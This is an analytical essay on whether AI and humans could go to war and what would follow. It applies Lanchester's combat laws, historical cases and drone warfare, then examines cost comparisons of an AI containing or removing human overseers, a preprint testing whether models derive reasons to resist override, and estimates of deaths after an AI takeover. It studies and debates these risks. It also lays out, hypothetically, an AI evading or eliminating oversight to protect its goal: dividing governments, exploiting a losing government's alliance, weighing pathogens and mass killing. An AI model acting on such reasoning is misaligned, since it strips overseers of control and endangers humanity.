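Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights cannot make war more likely, because war is practically certain without rights. But that near-certainty follows from the payoffs they chose. They acknowledge that the situation without rights might be a different game, and in some such games the two sides can leave each other alone without any new laws. If peace were possible that way, people would gain less from granting rights, and they would still risk an AI growing rich enough to win a war.

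## How far numbers and resources decide a war

In the bargaining model, the terms of peace depend on each side's chance of winning, and the easiest way to estimate that chance is to compare the sides' numbers. People who expect robots to be defeated base this on the number of robots, while Karnofsky counts copies of an AI and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both assume that the larger side usually wins, which military theorists have been testing for more than a century.

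### What an extra fighter is worth

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, argued that the value of numbers depends on the weapons. Take a gun battle in the open between a Blue force of B fighters and a Red force of R, in which everyone can aim at any enemy. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dB/dt = −cR and dR/dt = −kB

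Here c is the effectiveness of each Red fighter and k that of each Blue fighter. If c and k are equal, B² − R² stays constant throughout the battle. In any short interval, B² falls by about 2B times Blue's losses, which are proportional to R. R² falls by about 2R times Red's losses, which are proportional to B. So both squares fall by the same amount.

Suppose 2,000 Blue fighters meet 1,000 Red ones. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 3 million, so when the last Red fighter falls, Blue has √3,000,000, or about 1,730, left and has lost only about 270. Blue's numbers help it in two ways, because it fires more shots and Red's shots are spread over more targets. An army's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, which gives the square law its name.

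Swords work differently. A general might bring twice as many men to the field, but along an unbroken line each man still fights about one opponent. Equally good fighters then die in equal numbers, and 2,000 beat 1,000 with 1,000 left. Lanchester found the same pattern when both sides fire into an area without aiming at individuals, since a larger force gives the enemy more people to hit:

dB/dt = −cBR and dR/dt = −kBR

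Under this linear law, fighting strength is effectiveness multiplied by number, with no squaring.

If 100,000 robots fought the world's roughly 20 million active soldiers, the soldiers would outnumber the robots 200 to 1. For an even fight under the linear law, each robot would have to be 200 times as effective as a soldier. Under the square law, it would have to be 200², or 40,000, times as effective. A robot could reach that figure by killing 200 times as fast as a soldier and being 200 times as hard to kill.

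Lanchester's example shows why a smaller force needs a large advantage in quality to make up for its numbers. He assumed that a machine-gunner could do as much damage as 16 riflemen, and calculated that it would take 250 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen. Each gunner replaces only four riflemen because the enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so the gunner survives a quarter as long.

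### When each law applies

The 40,000 figure is close to the best case for humans, because it assumes that all 20 million soldiers can shoot at the robots at once. In practice, most would be out of range, on another continent or waiting for transport. The square law also assumes that fighters can see their targets. Lanchester did not apply it to small forces that are hidden or dug in, and he thought it suited ships and aircraft better than armies.

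*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to hand weapons and indirect fire, such as shelling a position out of sight, and the square law to direct fire. A war involving robots would probably involve both kinds of fighting. Soldiers shooting at a robot they can see would be closer to the square law, and artillery shelling a wood where robots might be hiding would be closer to the linear law.

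Each side would try to fight under the law that favoured it. In another of Lanchester's examples, 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, each gunner is worth 16 riflemen, so the 100 gunners are worth 1,600 and win. If the riflemen rush forward until they can pick out individual gunners, they can lose half their number on the way and still win, because 600² is more than twice 16 × 100². A small force of very good robots would therefore want to keep its distance from a large human army, which would want to get close.

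### Tests on real battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where American forces attacked a Japanese garrison on a small island. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.99). The linear law accounted for 90%, so the battle does not distinguish very clearly between the two laws. Iwo Jima was also unusually close to Lanchester's assumptions, since the garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements.

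Lanchester's laws fit larger land battles much less well. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, fitted the laws to daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War. For Kursk, where German and Soviet armies fought in 1943, every law Lucas and Turkes tried had an R² of only about 0.1, according to Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*. Counting tanks and artillery as well as soldiers didn't help. For the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, an early analysis of ten days favoured the linear law, but *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the data from the whole campaign.

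A later study of Kursk counted only the troops who were fighting each day. The linear law then reached 0.62 and the square law 0.29. When the researchers also divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, all the laws reached about 0.8. This higher figure is weak support for Lanchester, because a model that ignored troop numbers and predicted the average losses for each phase did just as well.

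In the same data, Pincombe and his co-authors found that on days when the Soviet side had relatively more soldiers, it also suffered relatively more losses, the opposite of what the square law predicts. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, although the researchers doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that Soviet losses closely followed German ammunition use multiplied by Soviet numbers. But for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day had no relation to how many German soldiers were there.

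Lanchester expected aircraft to follow the square law closely, since many aircraft can attack one from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested this on several air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't obey the law. Instead, they found a consistent difference between attacking and defending. This is a reason not to apply the square law to drone swarms just because they resemble the kind of force Lanchester had in mind.

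These tests give little reason to trust either 200 or 40,000 as a forecast. The two figures are more useful for showing how much depends on whether the larger side can get its numbers into the fight. The tests don't show that numbers are useless, because wartime records are poor and commanders usually avoid the hopelessly uneven battles that would show the effect of numbers most clearly.

### Who wins whole wars

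A war lasts longer than a battle, so population and industry have more time to affect the outcome. Political scientists often measure them with an index of six quantities: military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. To compare two countries, they usually divide one side's score by the sum of both scores.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes between states. They then used machine learning to work out how to combine the same underlying data, and the resulting predictions improved on random guessing by about ten times as much. Data on resources therefore does help predict who will win, but adding it into a single score loses most of that information. Many of these disputes end without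 a war, so the result is partly about which side backs down.

Wars between great powers are a closer comparison, but there have been few. In nine such conflicts over about 160 years, the side that spent more on its military beforehand won six, and the side with the larger peacetime army won only four. Tossing a coin would pick at least six of the nine winners about a quarter of the time.

One reason for the weak results is that totals ignore what a country must spend to sustain itself. Beckley's *The Power of Nations* proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets, because population and GDP exaggerate the strength of countries with many people to support. The same correction would matter in a war with AI. Humanity has to feed eight billion people, including children and the sick, before it can spend anything on fighting. An AI population would have costs too, mainly chips and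 electricity, but it could switch off copies it didn't need.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, objects to measuring a country's power as a single total, because different kinds of power are hard to convert into one another. A country can't turn steel into diplomatic influence as it can turn dollars into euros. Kitchen also notes that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians changed how they calculated it, which didn't make the country almost twice as powerful. Anyone who added humanity's soldiers, money and factories into one figure to compare with an AI's would have the same problem, and would have no past wars between humans and AIs to help choose the weights.

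The two world wars are better evidence that resources matter, because the side with more soldiers and weapons won both. But *Why the Wealthy Won* argues that economic strength began to matter only once the first attacks had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941. Before that, Germany had overrun much of Europe faster than its enemies could mobilise. France fell in six weeks in 1940, so the Allies lost the use of its factories.

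Humanity's resources would help it most in a long war, so an AI that understood this would try to win quickly or gain control of those resources before fighting. But an attack that wrecked the economy would also hurt an AI that still depended on it.

### Why smaller forces win

The military analyst Stephen Biddle thinks that counting fails because it leaves out how armies fight. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he divides theories of victory into those based on numbers, on technology and on force employment, his term for the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses what it has. In *Military Power* (2006), he says that standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips.

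His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Before the war, experts used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgement to forecast American losses. The closest estimate was more than twice the true number. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high.

Since at least 1900, modern weapons have killed almost anyone who moves in the open in large groups. Biddle argues that armies survive by using what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small units while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Commanders hold back reserves and concentrate troops only where they need them. This makes an army much less exposed to enemy weapons, including advanced ones. A larger army that can't fight this way may lose its numerical advantage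 before it gets close enough to use it. Superior numbers can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how well each side uses the system.

Biddle's theory covers conventional land wars for territory. It excludes guerrilla war, strategic bombing of civilians and weapons of mass destruction. A war with AI might consist largely of these or of cyberattacks. Biddle's general point would still apply, because how well each side used its machines would matter as well as how many it had.

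Good tactics take training, and richer countries can afford more of it. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley, 2010) examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that the more economically developed side consistently did better, soldier for soldier. Once Beckley took development into account, differences in culture and education no longer seemed to matter, and democracy appeared to be a slight handicap. He measured the ratio of the two sides' casualties, and an army can inflict more casualties than it suffers and still lose. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) therefore overstates the finding when it describes income per head as the best single predictor of which side won.

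Beckley also points out that military skill is perishable, because every new class of soldiers needs training and existing units must keep practising. AI systems might not have this problem. Once one copy had learned to command a drone unit well, every other copy could have the same skill without practising. If Biddle is right about the importance of tactics, sharing skills this way could help an AI more than having a large number of robots. But the AI would still need real combat to learn from, and any mistakes one copy learned would spread to the others.

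Weaker sides also win by refusing to fight the kind of war their enemy is good at. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 conflicts since 1800 in which one side was far stronger in soldiers and population. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but its win rate fell from about 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to less than half after 1950.

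Arreguín-Toft argues that strategy explains much of why weaker sides win. When both sides fought directly, or both fought indirectly, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When the weaker side took the opposite approach, such as answering a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare, it won about 63% of the time. The gap is large, though the two groups may differ in other ways, since a movement that can sustain a guerrilla war often has mountains to hide in or a foreign government supplying it.

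Whether this favours humans or AI depends on which is weaker. If AI were weaker, it could hide copies of itself on many computers and avoid open battle, though it couldn't hide large data centres, which need huge amounts of power. If humans were weaker, they could disperse and sabotage power lines. But many of the weaker sides in Arreguín-Toft's cases won because a distant great power decided the war wasn't worth continuing and withdrew, as the United States did in Vietnam. An AI fighting for control of the Earth would have nowhere to withdraw to, and if it feared being shut down, it couldn't safely stop fighting.

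### The Spanish conquests

In the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, a few hundred people appeared to defeat millions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

Steel weapons and horses gave the Spanish an advantage in battle, but these figures leave out most of the people who fought on their side. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. The allies also supplied porters and food, and without them Cortés could hardly have surrounded a city of perhaps 200,000 people.

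Disease also contributed much to the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for only a few months. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro arrived. That war began after the previous emperor died, possibly in an epidemic. Pizarro then found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule.

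The conquests are therefore weak evidence that a small force can win alone, but much better evidence that it can win by joining an existing conflict. An AI might do the same by offering one government weapons or intelligence to use against another. Each government might see the other as a greater danger than the AI. The AI would also be immune to any pathogen it released, as many Spaniards were to smallpox.

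But the Tlaxcalans could not have known what Spanish rule would bring, and joining Cortés looked like a sensible way to defeat an old enemy. People today have had much more warning about AI, but that may not stop a government that is losing a war from allying with an AI if it thinks it can deal with the AI afterwards.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of what happens when cheap machines do much of the killing. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day, which is five or six for each kilometre of a front line around 1,000 kilometres long. Most are small and cost hundreds of dollars, while the tanks they attack cost millions.

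Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's one-way attack drones failed to reach their targets because of jamming, bad weather or pilot error. A force can sustain that failure rate if it replaces its drones quickly, so the production rate of such weapons matters more than the number in stock. Humanoid robots would be much harder to replace at that rate because they cost far more and take longer to build.

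Drones haven't removed people from the war. A small attack drone typically has a crew of two to four, including a pilot, someone who prepares the explosives and often someone who watches the area through a second drone. A British general wrote in the preface to Lanchester's book that an aeroplane in 1916 needed about twelve officers and men. Crews are smaller now, and one crew can use up many drones in a day, but it still depends on mechanics, drivers and factory workers.

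Machines have also begun to take over some of the infantry's work. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, which soldiers steered from a distance. Some drones can now follow a target by themselves over the last few hundred metres, so jamming the pilot's signal no longer stops them. If software took over the rest of the flight, an AI with access to a stock of drones would need fewer human accomplices, though it would still need someone to charge the batteries and attach the explosives.

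Drones have helped Ukraine hold off a country with several times its population, which is evidence against judging a war by total numbers. But they didn't give either side a quick victory, because both had them and adapted. Both also relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so China had considerable influence over how many drones they could build, even though it wasn't fighting. An AI planning to fight with drones would face the same dependence.

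### Which numbers count

The number that matters changes during a war. At the start, it is the number of armed machines and people each side can command. If an AI took control of a million military drones on the first day, the few humanoid robots in factories would hardly matter. After some months, it is the number of replacements each side can make, which depends on factories and electricity. Copies of an AI matter throughout for planning, hacking and steering machines, but even a billion copies would have no army without machines to steer.

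Humanity's total population matters only to the extent that people fight on the same side at the same time. Lanchester showed that an army of 50,000 could fight armies of 40,000 and 30,000 one after the other on even terms, but would be only about half as strong as the two combined. By the same formula, the 20 million soldiers facing 100,000 robots would be weaker if they fought in separate groups, one after another.

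| How the soldiers fight under the square law | Effectiveness each robot needs for an even fight |
|---|---|
| All 20 million together | 40,000 times a soldier's |
| As 10 armies of 2 million, met one at a time | 4,000 times |
| As 200 armies of 100,000, met one at a time | 200 times |
| 11 million against the robots and 9 million on their side | 400 times |

Splitting the soldiers into 200 separate armies removes all the advantage that the square law gives them over the linear law. Winning over 9 million of them helps the AI almost as much. Either would be easier for the AI than building a robot 40,000 times as effective as a soldier.

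Civilians add even less in open battle unless they organise. By the same formula, eight billion people who fought the robots one at a time would be as strong as about 89,000 fighting together. But the formula doesn't apply to people who hide. If 100,000 robots divided the world's land between them, each would have to search about 1,500 square kilometres.

A large population is hard to occupy even after its armies have lost. One rule of thumb for occupying a hostile population is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents, which would mean 160 million for the whole world. The evidence behind the rule is thin, and an AI could use cameras and phones to do much of the watching. It would still need people or robots to make arrests, and until there were far more robots, it would have to persuade or force people to police one another. Empires have often ruled this way, with local officials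 and soldiers greatly outnumbering the conquerors.

Whether humans would act together depends partly on how a war began. An open attack on everyone would push governments to unite, but if an AI attacked one country while trading with the rest, the rest might hesitate to join the war. The United States entered the Second World War more than two years after Germany invaded Poland, and only after Japan had attacked it. An AI that gave each government a reason to stay out would face much less than the combined strength of humanity, even if people outnumbered robots by thousands to one.

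## Whether removing a threat costs an AI less than containing it

An AI that kept governments divided might defeat them one at a time, but it would not have to destroy them afterwards, or fight them at all. It would have reason to remove them only if that were better for it than the alternatives, such as containing them, and the drawbacks of each option change as the AI grows stronger.

### Comparing the costs

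Suppose an AI values its goal at 100, and people have a 5% chance of stopping it before it achieves anything. If the AI leaves them alone, it loses 5 on average.

Suppose an AI counts losing everything as a loss of 100 units of resources. It could contain the threat from people, perhaps through a deal that gives them less reason to interfere. If containment uses 1 unit and lowers the risk of losing everything to 1%, the expected loss is 2 units. The AI could also try to remove the people. If the attempt uses 3 units and has a 10% chance of ending with the AI losing everything, the expected loss is 13 units, so the AI should choose containment.

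Most of that 13 comes from the risk of failure, which would shrink as the AI became more powerful. If removal had an upfront cost of 0.5, it would cost less than containment whenever its chance of failure was below 1.5%.

But a stronger AI would also be harder to stop and easier to protect. If people had only a 0.2% chance of stopping it, leaving them alone would cost 0.2. If containment then cost 0.1 in total, removal would again cost the most. Removal would also cost more if the AI lost something by it, such as human work worth 4.

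| Situation | Leave people alone | Contain them | Remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal might fail | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Removal is cheap and certain | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Removal is cheap and certain, but people do useful work | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Removal is cheap and certain, but people can hardly threaten the AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example the AI has reason to remove people only if it is almost sure to win, has little use for them, and would still need a lot of resources to contain them. It might never meet all three conditions if the abilities that made victory certain also let it contain people with few resources. The main reason to think it could meet them is that people might build a competing AI, and preventing that would take constant monitoring.

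Time could also favour removal, because the AI would attack only once but might have to contain people for as long as they exist. If it lost 2 every year to containment, it would lose 14 over seven years, more than from the risky attack. However, the AI could choose again each year, and it would have a reason to delay an attack if it expected its odds to improve.

### The price of human override

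*The Veto Variable*, a preprint by Aaron Kingsley Clark, generalizes this kind of comparison. Clark starts with what an AI loses by leaving people in charge. Suppose the AI would achieve X if nobody ever intervened. If people have a chance v of intervening, and the AI loses L when they do, it can expect to achieve X − vL. In the paper's example, X and L are both 100 and v is 5%, so the AI can expect 95.

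An AI would face this cost whatever its goal, whether curing a disease or making paperclips. Clark assumes that the goal takes time, that the AI must keep running with the same goal to achieve it, and that the AI sees every intervention as pure interference. Clark accepts that these assumptions make the result nearly true by definition. The result also doesn't establish how large the cost is. Hardware failures and competing AIs impose similar costs on any long-term goal.

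The more useful part of the preprint is about how an AI might respond. It could comply and accept the risk. It could become indispensable, so that people would lose too much by stopping it. It could influence people to make them less inclined to intervene, or it could remove them. Clark argues that price decides between these responses, and calculates how much better or worse each would be than complying:

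gain = qG − c − p(D − vL)

Here q is the chance that the response works, G is what the AI recovers if it does, and c is what the AI gives up to make the attempt. The chance that the attempt provokes people to intervene is p, and D is what the AI loses if they do. For the risky attack in the illustration, the formula gives 0.9 × 5 − 3 − 0.1 × (100 − 5), or −8. The AI loses 5 if it leaves people alone and an expected 13 if it tries to remove them, so trying to remove them is worse by 8.

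If people supply the AI with things worth S, successfully removing them gains it only vL − S. If vL is 5 and S is 8, the AI would end up 3 worse off even if the attack used no resources and was certain to work. An AI's dependence on human labour therefore protects people even if the AI could easily beat them, but only while S is larger than vL.

People can make removal less attractive to an AI by detecting attempts, responding severely and continuing to supply things the AI needs. Severity has a limit, because no response can take away more than everything the AI has. If everything it has is worth 100 and an attack has a 99.9% chance of success, the threat of losing it all lowers the expected value of attacking by only 0.1. Making an attack likely to fail is a much stronger deterrent than threatening a harsher punishment. Clark also points out that the comparison covers one decision at a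 time, so a response that isn't worthwhile today may become worthwhile later.

Employees and companies face a similar choice about the people who can fire or regulate them. They almost never try to destroy those people, but many companies lobby their regulators or become too big to fail. Clark's main worry is that AI systems would do the same. The comparison suggests that an AI that depends on people as much as a company does is unlikely to try to remove them, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could run its own economy.

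A benevolent goal would not fully solve this problem. An AI that wanted people to flourish could not achieve that by killing everyone, but it might still gain by making its overseers' power meaningless. Clark estimates that there are roughly 20,000 overseers, or about one person in 400,000, counting the staff of leading AI companies and their regulators. An AI that added up everyone's welfare would give very little weight to harm that fell only on this group. The argument fails if the AI also counts everyone else's interest in living under accountable control, which seems a strong reason to include that interest in its goal.

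An AI can also lower the chance of intervention by behaving well and letting people see that it does. If this reduced v from 5% to 1%, the AI's expected loss from complying would be 1, which is less than its expected loss from containment in the illustration. If people had good reason to trust the AI, vL would be close to zero, and no response that involved a large loss would be worthwhile.

### Testing the argument on AI models

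Clark also tested whether current AI models would reach the first part of this argument on their own. Clark gave eight models, each from a different developer, an abstract description of an agent with a fixed goal that people could override, and asked what followed from it. The test looked for three conclusions: that the override lowers how much the agent can expect to achieve, that this holds whatever the goal is, and that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Clark registered the scoring rules before running the test.

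In the pilot, none of the eight models met all three criteria, largely because the rules required an explicit remark that the goal's content didn't matter, and no model made one. Three models also did not reach the last conclusion, because the description had put the override outside the agent's control and they inferred that the agent could do nothing about it. Clark thought this reading was arguably correct.

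For the main test, Clark separated people's power to intervene from their willingness to use it, changed how the second conclusion was scored, and asked each model for ten answers. Six of the eight models reached all three conclusions in more than half of their answers. Of the 79 answers collected, 76 contained the first conclusion, 78 the second and 60 the third.

The result shows that current models can follow the argument once they have its premises. But the description supplied the most contested premise, that intervention never helps the agent, and the test did not cover whether removal was the best response. A model can explain what an imaginary agent has reason to do without having that reason itself, and Clark says the test establishes nothing about what deployed systems want. The test was also small, a length limit cut off 17 answers, and a single AI model did all the scoring.

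### An AI that is unsure of its goal

Clark makes an exception for an AI that is unsure of its own goal, drawing on a model called the off-switch game. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Without an off switch, the plan's expected value is 80. If people would stop the plan whenever it would do harm, and only then, the expected value rises to 90, so the AI should want them to keep the switch.

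In this example, the AI should still prefer to have the switch even if people sometimes stopped a good plan, as long as they did so less than about one time in nine. It would value the switch less if it underestimated how likely it was to be wrong, or if it could get the same information elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that is sure of its goal but expects to make errors in pursuing it. But Clark suspects that most AI systems will treat their goals as settled, partly because today's training methods don't build in explicit uncertainty about them. This is a conjecture, and Clark concedes that current evidence is against it. If training determines whether an AI treats correction as help or interference, developers may be able to make removing a threat unattractive to the AI without making it difficult.

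### Whether an AI that had won would kill people

After a successful takeover, the AI would no longer face much risk of losing a war. It would still have to decide whether to keep people alive, and that would depend on how many resources this took and whether the AI had any reason to provide them.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. One reason is that it could use the energy stored in living things. It could also use all the light from the Sun, in which case the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched anyone. He also cites the threat of a competing AI. He too points to what happened to horses once machines replaced them, in reply to the suggestion that people would still be useful. He adds that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025,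 he said that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares by asking for numbers and offered some of his own. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. The fraction is so small because he assumed that the AI could eventually spread to other galaxies. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay this by closer to a month than a year, so the AI would lose very little of what it could have reached.

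If the AI's goal is worth 100 and that value rises in proportion to resources, a billionth of those resources is worth 0.0000001, far less than the 2 lost to containment in the illustration. Christiano also thought that an advanced AI civilisation could protect itself from people with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and that people would then have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it.

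These are guesses, but they weaken Soares's argument that killing people would be easier than monitoring them. Killing them might well be easier, but if both took so few resources, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would outweigh the difference.

Yudkowsky objects that an AI would need a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so took few resources. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. An AI collecting the rest would give up only that fraction by leaving the Earth its share. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

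This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people would be safe because the universe is large, but not to Christiano, who argues that the AI might well want to spare them. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and pointed out that most societies would spend far more on many aims, including preserving the environment and avoiding killing people they mostly don't care about. An AI's preferences might be equally varied, particularly about the civilisation that created it.

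On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the resources for Chapter 5, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In the exchange with Christiano, however, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. He expected it to build its own improved version of humans, which he would not count as humanity surviving.

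Soares and Christiano therefore disagree less about costs than about what an AI's leftover preferences would be. Even if Soares is right that indifference would be fatal, people might still survive if few AIs were completely indifferent.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). They all assume that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and they exclude cases where the AIs gained it through deals that they largely keep. Given such a takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. "Death" here includes changing someone into a completely different person against their will. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

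| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| A motive to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people die on average if there is no extinction |

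The overall figure of one half comes from adding the 25% chance of extinction to the remaining 75% multiplied by 35%, which gives 51%.

Industrial expansion is the largest cause of extinction in these estimates, but also the one an AI could prevent with the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. The AIs could house people in shelters while using the rest of the planet. Preserving the Earth itself would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth.

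Greenblatt guesses there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these imply a chance of about 70% that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were so impatient that they counted a month's delay as a serious loss. They might also never act on such a low priority, much as people neglect small things they would like to do.

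Competition between AIs could also keep an AI from acting on a small motive to spare people. If all AIs delayed their expansion by a month, together they might lose almost nothing, but an AI that delayed while its competitors kept expanding might lose most of its share. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The loss from sparing people therefore depends on how many AIs there are and whether they can agree to share it.

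The 85% is the weakest of these numbers. It rests partly on AIs caring about people, but Greenblatt also expects that other civilisations might reward an AI for keeping humans alive, and that the AI might anticipate this. A reader replying to Redwood Research accepted the basic argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10% to 15%. No experiment has yet shown which figure is closer to the truth.

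Readers also disputed whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. In a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. An AI might similarly prefer a world with people to one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy even more. A billionth of all reachable galaxies could be an entire galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

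Greenblatt replied that the estimates concern AIs willing to give up a billionth of their resources, however large that amount is. People often behave like this, since few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to get one more galaxy. But Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The peaches example shows that needing only a small sacrifice helps only if the AI has the right kind of preference, which makes 85% look optimistic.

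Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic too. In the same discussion, his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity rose to about 35%, and he put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. These estimates also assume that AIs have taken over.

Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people during the takeover, because they would have more trouble making sure of victory any other way. A very powerful AI could spare people who were no threat to it. This fits the comparison between removing and containing a threat, in which an AI has most reason to remove people while containing them still takes a lot of resources.

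Most human coups kill only a small fraction of a country's population, which is some evidence that a takeover needn't kill many people. Greenblatt found this moderately persuasive. But other readers pointed out that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and that mass killing can bring sanctions that make it harder to sell what they have captured. An AI that no longer needed workers or customers would have neither reason to avoid mass killing.

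Another commentator, Levin, argues that a conflict would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. If an AI's expansion began to make the Earth uninhabitable, people would resist. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would destroy them to end the threat they posed. Levin adds that hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly.

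Levin also compares the outcome to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because a crash is over in seconds, whereas people in a war can surrender, hide or make peace. The argument about resistance is better, but it gives an AI a reason to kill people only while they can still seriously harm it.

Levin estimates a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. The figures are consistent only if Levin gives almost no chance to a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, which Greenblatt considers a serious possibility.

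Levin also doubts that an AI would make these calculations rationally. Levin observes that when current models defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or deliberately malicious character. A more powerful system that failed in the same way might attack people even when it would lose almost nothing by sparing them.

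## Whether a bargain can hold when power shifts and rivals are many

Even if people and an AI can find a deal that both prefer to war, they still have to keep it. An AI that accepts modest terms today might demand far better ones once it grows stronger, and people would know this when they made the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that both sides would gain from an agreement but one can't trust the other to honour it.

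### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war destroys a fifth of everything still to be divided, and the winner keeps the rest. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war in the first round and a 95% chance in the second.

If people attack in the first round, they have a 70% chance of winning 1.6, which is worth 1.12. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize of 1 in that round. Fighting in the second round would give them an expected 0.04 (5% of 0.8), so an AI that set the terms would offer them no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.04 to them, so they do better by attacking.

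| | People get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first round | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Peace, with the AI setting the later terms | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Peace, if the AI promises people 0.2 later and keeps its word | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Both sides would prefer the kept promise to war. But once the second round came, people would have to accept 0.04, and the AI would have no reason to give them the other 0.16.

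A preventive war is a war that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He expects AI to cause unusually large power shifts, because models improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development.

The AI would much rather wait, since peace is worth twice as much to it as war. But if it was sure that people were about to attack, and striking first would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 40%, it should strike, because its expected payoff would rise from 0.48 to 0.64. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that a first-strike advantage works like a large, rapid power shift, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

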